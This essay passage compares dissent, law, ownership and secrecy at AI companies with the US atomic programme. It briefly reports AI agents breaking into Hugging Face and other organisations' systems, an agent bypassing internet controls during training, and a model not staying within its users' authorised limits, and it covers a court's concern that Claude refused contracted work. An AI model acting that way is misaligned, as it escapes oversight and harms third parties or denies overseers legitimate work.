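### Objecting from the inside

Most dissent stops short of an open letter. Before and after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI staff complained to the company's leaders and board that its security was poor, five people told Reuters for a report published in November 2026. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

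Leopold Aschenbrenner raised security concerns at OpenAI in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker broke into the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and said it did so because he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says the company had earlier reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

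The Reuters report appeared weeks after federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The employees may have got much of what they wanted, but it is hard to give their complaints much credit, because the change came years late and after a summer in which OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

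Dismissals like Aschenbrenner's are hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still at the company knows this. Even talking to Congress may be risky. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), a statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports an unproven allegation that Meta dismissed two employees after they helped a Senate committee.

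### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who helped train new models, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. He found the company's efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

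Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). His first shares would have vested in about November, the month of Anthropic's public share sale. Most researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere, notably at Google, had worked there for years and presumably had vested stock. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

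Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, though he had none in Anthropic. In November Zvi noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which presumably means his OpenAI stake. According to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025), OpenAI for years did not let employees give their equity to charity, and it changed this policy in November 2025 after growing complaints.

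Rotblat had to hide his reasons from his colleagues, whereas Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon's former colleagues could also respond publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

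Dissent at AI companies still seems to carry risks, especially when it goes beyond general warnings about AI. Anthropic's chief executive himself warns about catastrophe, so an employee who says that AI could kill everyone is hardly contradicting him. Coxon accused Anthropic of nothing specific, and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. The people who seem to have run into trouble embarrassed their employers with narrower complaints, about security at OpenAI or the launch of a particular product. In the nuclear programme, even the general objections were secret. Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in a classified report.

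### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. They fit AI poorly because a company can train and release a dangerous model without breaking any law. The signatories of the 2024 letter made the same complaint. A 2016 federal statute also lets an employee give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

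California has gone further than most states with SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. A danger is catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but they are not protected if they go to a newspaper. A researcher like Coxon, who trained models and announced his fears on social media, would probably meet neither requirement.

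Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show what legal protection is missing elsewhere. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only when they come from government employees. On this point a federal scientist today is better off than an AI researcher, though Oppenheimer had no such protection in 1954.

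The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the same standard to AI companies. Current and former employees and contractors could report a danger without showing that it was illegal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker whose employer retaliated could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. Senator Coons's office (2025) lists sponsors from both parties and a companion bill in the House.

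Even so, Congress had not passed it by late 2026. Grassley tried in September to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still working on that bill at the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

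California's protection may not last either. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors has since been rewriting it to override only the weaker state laws.

The law protects investors better than the public. The National Whistleblower Center explains in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI employees can sometimes use the Dodd-Frank Act if a listed company breaks securities law in how it markets its technology or raises money. Now that Anthropic is listed, an employee who reports that it misled shareholders about a dangerous model may be protected and could earn a reward from the regulator. If Anthropic had described the danger to shareholders accurately, the employee would have no claim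 under securities law, however dangerous the model was.

### Joining a rival or founding one

Oppenheimer lost all nuclear weapons work in 1954 because the government was the only American employer in that field, though he could still do physics. An AI researcher who disagrees with her employer and leaves can often do the same work at another company nearby, partly because California refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research in May 2024, complaining that the company put products before safety, and joined Anthropic within the month.

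Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after disagreements about its direction and about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its seven cofounders have since signed a nonbinding pledge to give away 80% of their equity. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) values the pledged share at about $113 billion, which implies that their combined stake is worth about $141 billion. They could not have known in 2020 that leaving would make them this rich, but no dissenter of the atomic era did nearly as well financially.

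The closest atomic equivalent to an AI researcher who leaves to found a rival company is Teller. He thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, left in 1951 and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which the AEC opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. A dissenter could therefore get a rival laboratory if he wanted more weapons and the government agreed to pay for it. Oppenheimer probably could not have raised money for a laboratory intended to build fewer weapons. AI's private investors care less about a founder's motives and will finance a cautious company if they expect it to make money.

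The freedom to leave should give researchers some power over their employers. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that managers listen more carefully to people who can leave, but that an organisation loses its best critics when they do. OpenAI has shown both effects. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He returned within five days. No group of atomic scientists ever forced the AEC to act so quickly, but the OpenAI employees used their power to restore their chief executive, at a time when a sale of their shares was pending. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2024 had no comparable effect on it, and their departure left fewer people inside to object.

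Anthropic's founders can answer that they changed the industry from outside. In 2023 the company published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. A few former employees with an open letter probably could not have achieved that. But Reuters' sources at OpenAI said management was too busy chasing competitors, including Anthropic, to fix the company's security. Anthropic's founders did not start the race, since Google would have competed with OpenAI anyway, but they probably made it faster. The case for founding a cautious rival therefore depends on whether the example it sets outweighs the pressure it adds. So far the example appears to have led other companies to publish policies, but competitive pressure affects what they do every day.

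Leaving for a rival works best as dissent when the complaint is about one employer. Leike could reasonably think that his research would get more support at Anthropic. But Coxon objected to the competition between companies, which another move would not have changed. He had already left OpenAI for the company best known for caution, where he found what he described to Mills as "excessive paranoia of OpenAI".

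## What changes when no state holds a monopoly on the technology?

Jacob Coxon could move from OpenAI to Anthropic because nobody has the exclusive right to build advanced AI. In 1946 Congress gave the American government the exclusive right to build nuclear weapons, and made it illegal for a private company to own a bomb or a plant that could make the explosive for one. A scientist who objected to a weapon in 1950 had one government to persuade, but an AI researcher who persuades her employer to stop may only change which company builds the technology first.

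### What the Atomic Energy Commission owned

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all the material in the United States that could make a bomb explode, including any produced later. The act called this "fissionable material", a term that meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the AEC found capable of releasing a lot of energy in a chain reaction. Private owners lost their title but received fair payment. The AEC could lend the material to hospitals and researchers, in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to take it back from anyone who ignored the safety rules.

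The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford, but could own only research facilities too small to do this. Anyone could mine uranium on private land, but a miner needed a licence to sell the ore, and the AEC could requisition it.

Only the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could make nuclear weapons, and only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The president also decided each year how much fissionable material the plants should produce, and he could order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The armed forces were therefore the only lawful customer. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that people often cite the Act as the only formal statutory basis for the president's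 power to launch nuclear weapons, although it covers only their manufacture and transfer to the armed forces.

Congress also removed the usual reward for inventors by barring patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons. The Act cancelled existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report any new discovery to the AEC within 60 days. Because the details were also Restricted Data, a physicist who thought of a better bomb could not sell the idea to anyone else.

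The government's monopoly covered nuclear materials, plants and weapons, but not physics. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to support private research and forbade it to put secrecy terms into research contracts beyond what the law required. Scientists could also quit, but they lost access to the weapons when they did.

Nationalising nuclear technology was unusually easy because the government had already paid for nearly everything it took. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 mostly transferred the Manhattan Project's property to the Atomic Energy Commission and kept private owners from setting up alongside it.

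### How Congress loosened the monopoly

By 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but only the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could own a reactor. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy a policy aim. It let companies own reactors under licence from the AEC and patent civil inventions, although for the first five years the AEC could require patent holders to license important inventions to others.

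A power company could own its reactor, but the government owned the enriched uranium inside it. Congress had declared it essential to the country's defence that the United States hold title to all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material. In 1964, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress removed the rule giving the government title to material that licensed plants used or produced, but kept the AEC's power to regulate it. Weapons remained a government monopoly throughout.

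By the mid-1960s, private companies owned civil nuclear power plants and ran them under federal licence, which is roughly what many people now propose for AI. But Congress created this arrangement by relaxing a government monopoly. The power companies gained something from each new law, so they had reason to accept the conditions. A licensing law for AI would restrict companies that already own their models, and they can afford to lobby against it.

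### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The American government owns neither the leading AI models nor the chips they need, and it cannot stop researchers from changing jobs. It took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions, but Intel makes few of those chips. The government buys AI, regulates it lightly, and issues the approvals that companies need for secret work and some exports. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, tested how much power these roles give the government.

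The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before approving it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, which had looser terms of use than the public version. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

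Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

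For the Pentagon, the issue was who decides how the military uses AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission in real time if they ever needed an exception. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

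Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law under which the president can make companies fill defence orders, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

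Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

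On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, citing two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief there on Anthropic's side. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

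Anthropic won in San Francisco on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had largely abandoned the memo's main argument, that Anthropic might access its models through a back door. Officials had also been discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which they would hardly have done if they suspected the company of sabotage.

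Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but her critics thought she still underestimated the problem it faced. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines the risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the danger under that Act can come from "any person", so the majority did not need to find Anthropic hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble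 intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought they made no difference. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company campaigned publicly on AI safety.

The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had found similar evidence unconvincing. The refusals she considered came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix them. An Anthropic executive had once questioned the use of Claude in an operation,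 but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

The majority's reasoning seems to apply to other AI companies as well as Anthropic, since every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Deciding what a model should refuse is a large part of safety researchers' work. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat the results as a security risk even when it accepts that the researchers meant well.

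For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures and the rest of the government can use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

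The Pentagon hurt Anthropic but did not get Claude on its own terms. DuPont could have turned down the hydrogen bomb plant in 1950, but it could not have supplied the material on condition that nobody use it against cities, because it did not own the material. Anthropic owned Claude, so it could set conditions on its use and withhold it when the Pentagon rejected them.

Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. Investors nevertheless valued it at $1.5 trillion in November. The valuation doesn't prove that an AI company can safely defy the Pentagon, because Lin had blocked the most dangerous measure, Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and Anthropic runs Claude on their computers. If the ban had survived, those companies might have had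 to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Testing and promises that companies can refuse

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and officials are supposed to see them before any other outside partner does. By early August the White House had completed a framework for the tests, which it kept confidential. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

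The order does not let officials demand a model, delay its release or make the company fix the problems they find. It may still give them some influence, since a company that learns of a serious flaw from the government will find it awkward to release the model anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. The European Union's AI Office can require access to a model under published law.

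RUSI, a defence think tank in London, doubts that the arrangement is as voluntary as it looks. A company that officials have just named a supply chain risk cannot easily refuse a government request. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two new models, which showed every company that officials could issue orders as well as requests. Companies also have a commercial motive to cooperate, because the government is a large customer and may favour those it trusts.

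On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its main terms are that each company will have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Forbes (2026), in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit (2026) points out in *'Robust Internal Control'*. He promised to appoint somebody to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

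A signatory that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. American regulators can still act against companies that deceive customers or shareholders, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep could count as deception. If a company skipped its audit, its employees would also have a specific broken promise to complain about. However, the accord does not require any company to stop training a model that its auditor thinks is dangerous.

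The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required every production contract to make the contractor submit to frequent inspection and follow the AEC's safety and security rules, so the AEC did not need an accord with DuPont.

### Should the government take over?

Some people want the government to own at least part of AI companies. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that it hold half of each large one. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that Trump administration officials have had preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about buying shares or taking a portion of the profits. Others are more concerned about China. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks. That same year Leopold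 Aschenbrenner, who was dismissed from OpenAI after writing a security memo, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would end up running such a project because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence.

The best reason for nationalisation is that it would end the race between American companies. The government, as sole owner, could pause a dangerous model without worrying that a domestic competitor would release one first. It could guard its models as carefully as the weapons laboratories guard warheads. Voters could also remove the people in charge. If AI takes over much of the economy's work, public ownership would give everybody a share of the profits.

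Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street article, thinks government ownership would affect AI as it does most industries, with officials having to choose which companies and technical approaches to back and competition no longer showing which ones work. He also fears for free speech because language models are becoming a main source of information. He thinks broad taxes and general regulation could deal with the same worries, and he objects to small equity stakes for the same reasons as outright ownership.

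The AEC's own history supports some of this criticism. It had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety in favour of promotion, and Congress split it up in the 1970s. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have the same conflict, with a great deal of money at stake. The Pentagon dispute suggests another problem. If Hegseth's government had owned Anthropic, nobody there could have refused him the two uses of Claude, whatever the researchers thought of its reliability. Nationalisation should appeal to people who worry mainly about companies racing each other and alarm those who worry mainly about what a government might do with AI, but many researchers worry about both.

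A government takeover would also be much harder than in 1946. At November's share price, half of Anthropic alone is worth about $750 billion, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Even after paying, the government would own the buildings, chips and models, but the researchers could retire or leave for a foreign rival. The Manhattan Project's scientists could also leave, but most of them weren't millionaires who could afford to retire.

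The government is more likely to take limited steps than to take over AI companies, and buying a minority stake might be the worst of those steps for safety. It would give the government a financial reason to want faster growth without the control to order a pause.

### Who can stop a model

Because the companies own their models, their leaders can halt work on them without government permission. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another agent bypassed the controls on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust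 of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools.

A week or so later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users authorised. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it had also halted outside cyber tests that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

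Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who trained as a physicist, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, can each decide not to release a model, though Hassabis has Google's management above him. No atomic scientist had that power. Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, but if he had tried to cancel the bomb test in New Mexico because he had doubts, General Groves would have replaced him. Other AI researchers also have easier access to the people who decide. An engineer at OpenAI who finds a fault in a model has to convince a few managers in the same building, while a junior physicist at Los Alamos had no realistic way of reaching Truman.

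The same executives can start again whenever they choose, and they stopped only after embarrassing accidents. OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, because its customers, a Senate committee and the press were all asking about Hugging Face. A pause can also be short. OpenAI's entry in Zvi's November comparison of new models was GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault by then, but no outside body had to confirm the fix.

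### When rivals carry on

Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing was probably a coincidence, but it illustrates what a company risks by stopping alone.

Anthropic had already rewritten its policy with this risk in mind. Its original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. The third version took effect on 24 February 2026, which happened to be the day Amodei met Hegseth. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

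There is a reasonable argument for requiring Anthropic to pause only when it has a significant lead. If it stops while OpenAI is level with it, the world gets the same dangerous technology at about the same time, from a company that Anthropic's staff trust less. A company with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety. But a company can easily fail to meet this condition, and then it doesn't have to pause. In Zvi's November comparison, Anthropic's best model was three points ahead of OpenAI's, and only a very scrupulous executive would call that a significant lead with $1.5 trillion at stake. If every company adopted the same policy, at most one of them would ever have to pause. The 2023 promise was demanding and perhaps unrealistic, but it gave employees something definite to hold the company to. An employee who thinks Anthropic should stop must now show both that a model is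 unsafe and that the competition is far enough behind.

Amodei wants companies to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and eventually cooperation between countries. Altman said he agreed. But coordination is difficult without a government because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Officials could approve or impose such an agreement, but the accord the companies signed later that month did neither.

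When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, he settled the matter for every American laboratory, as he would have if he had ordered it to stop. The General Advisory Committee, which wanted to stop it, had to persuade only him. It failed, but if it had succeeded, no American company would have built the bomb anyway and sold it to somebody else.

His decision did not determine what the Soviet Union would do. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s. They tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design them, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had addressed this problem in 1949 by proposing that Truman invite other countries to renounce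 the weapon with him. They argued that the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb anyway. Their case for stopping, like Anthropic's new policy, depended on being ahead.

The American monopoly did not stop even allies from building a bomb. The 1946 Act ended wartime cooperation with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. RUSI sees something similar starting now, as European governments respond to American control over access by planning their own models, and British defence companies have announced a "sovereign" one. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, which are free to download, are already the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. Even if the American government took over every AI company in the country, it would therefore still face the problem Truman did, that other countries can develop the technology too.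 Amodei has rivals both abroad and in San Francisco.

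## How do security clearance and secrecy differ?

During the Cold War, an American physicist needed the Atomic Energy Commission's permission to design nuclear weapons, read about them in any detail or advise on them. An AI researcher mainly needs a job at a private company, which then decides what she can see. The government plays no part unless she needs a visa or works on a secret contract.

### Restricted Data and the Q clearance

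Most American secrets are documents that an official has classified after deciding that they could do harm. Information about nuclear weapons is secret without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the explosive material for them or generating power from it, except what the AEC had chosen to release. Issues in Science and Technology calls such information "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists until somebody reviews and releases it.

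The definition covered data from any source. Read literally, it made a bomb design a government secret even if a professor worked it out at home, without a clearance or a government grant. Courts have hardly tested this reading. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had no clearance. The government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere.

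A person needed a Q clearance to see Restricted Data. The applicant filled in a long questionnaire about his homes, jobs, relatives and memberships, and gave his fingerprints. FBI agents talked to people who knew him and reported on his "character, associations, and loyalty", as the Act required. The AEC then decided whether clearing him would endanger the country. So many people needed a clearance that in 1952 Congress moved the routine investigations to the Civil Service Commission and left the FBI with the most sensitive ones. An applicant could fail because of his associations with a brother or an old friend. Most of the charges over which Oppenheimer lost his clearance concerned his associations.

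A Q clearance made a scientist eligible to see secrets, but he could see a particular secret only if his work required it. This rule dated from the Manhattan Project, which General Groves had divided into compartments. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that the project employed nearly one in every thousand Americans at its peak, and that the vast majority of its workers did not know what it was for.

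Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss the whole design at a weekly colloquium, because they couldn't help solve problems they didn't know about. This probably sped up work on the bomb. It may also have helped the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist from New York, passed what they learned there to Soviet agents.

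### What a clearance gave and what it took away

The General Advisory Committee could argue against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 because its members had clearances. They knew how far the design had progressed and what atomic bombs the country already had, and they could question the generals who wanted the new weapon. Physicists without a clearance mostly did not know the committee was meeting.

Even scientists with a clearance could not count on officials to listen to them. Wellerstein notes that wartime officials limited policy discussions to fewer than a dozen people. When scientists at the University of Chicago tried in 1945 to start a discussion about using the bomb on Japan, nobody in power took their proposals seriously. Officials kept Congress out as well. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, told Roosevelt that defending the project's budget before a committee would be "ruinous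 to the essential secrecy". Truman, who had tried as a senator to look into the project's spending, learned what it was for only when he became president.

A scientist gave up much of what he could say in public in return for access to secret work. Hans Bethe, a consultant to Los Alamos, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for the April 1950 issue of *Scientific American*. The AEC objected after printing had begun. The magazine cut several passages and destroyed 3,000 copies, although Bethe and the editors maintained that the technical facts in those passages were already public. The AEC still had some reason to object, because foreign readers could take Bethe's account of how the bomb might work as confirmation, whereas a physicist without a clearance could only guess.

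Bethe could still call the hydrogen bomb immoral, and he did, but he could not use facts he had learned in secret to support a technical or military argument. Oppenheimer had the same difficulty in 1953, when he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* asking the government to be more candid about the arms race. He complained that he had to describe the race without revealing anything about it, so his readers had to take the most important part of his case on trust.

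Officials could also use the system against people they disliked. Lawyers for scientists accused of disloyalty often could not see the relevant information because officials said national security forbade it. *Issues in Science and Technology* calls classification a "cudgel" for silencing critics. Soviet spies got deep into the bomb project despite these measures, which might have been justified if they had kept the bomb from Stalin. Wellerstein concludes that the secrecy kept out Congress and the American public more effectively than it kept out Stalin.

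### How AI companies keep secrets

An AI company relies on contracts and trade-secret law to keep its research secret. A confidentiality contract binds only the people who sign it. Trade-secret law punishes theft, but a researcher at another company who independently has the same idea can use or publish it. A company must also take reasonable steps to protect its information, or a court may decide that the information was never a trade secret. The AEC's Restricted Data, by contrast, kept its legal status even if it was badly guarded.

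The companies' internal limits look something like Groves's compartments. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* summarises a mid-2025 *Financial Times* report on a system OpenAI calls "information tenting", which restricted who could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms, and where they could discuss it. The company also put fingerprint scanners on doors and kept computers off the internet unless somebody approved the connection.

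These limits evidently had gaps. OpenAI's staff worried about the company's main store of code, which used to be hard to search because it was large and disorderly. AI agents can now search it quickly. According to The Indian Express, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached the store in July 2026 after using an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. In October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's internal message channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data taken as business contacts and basic account records.

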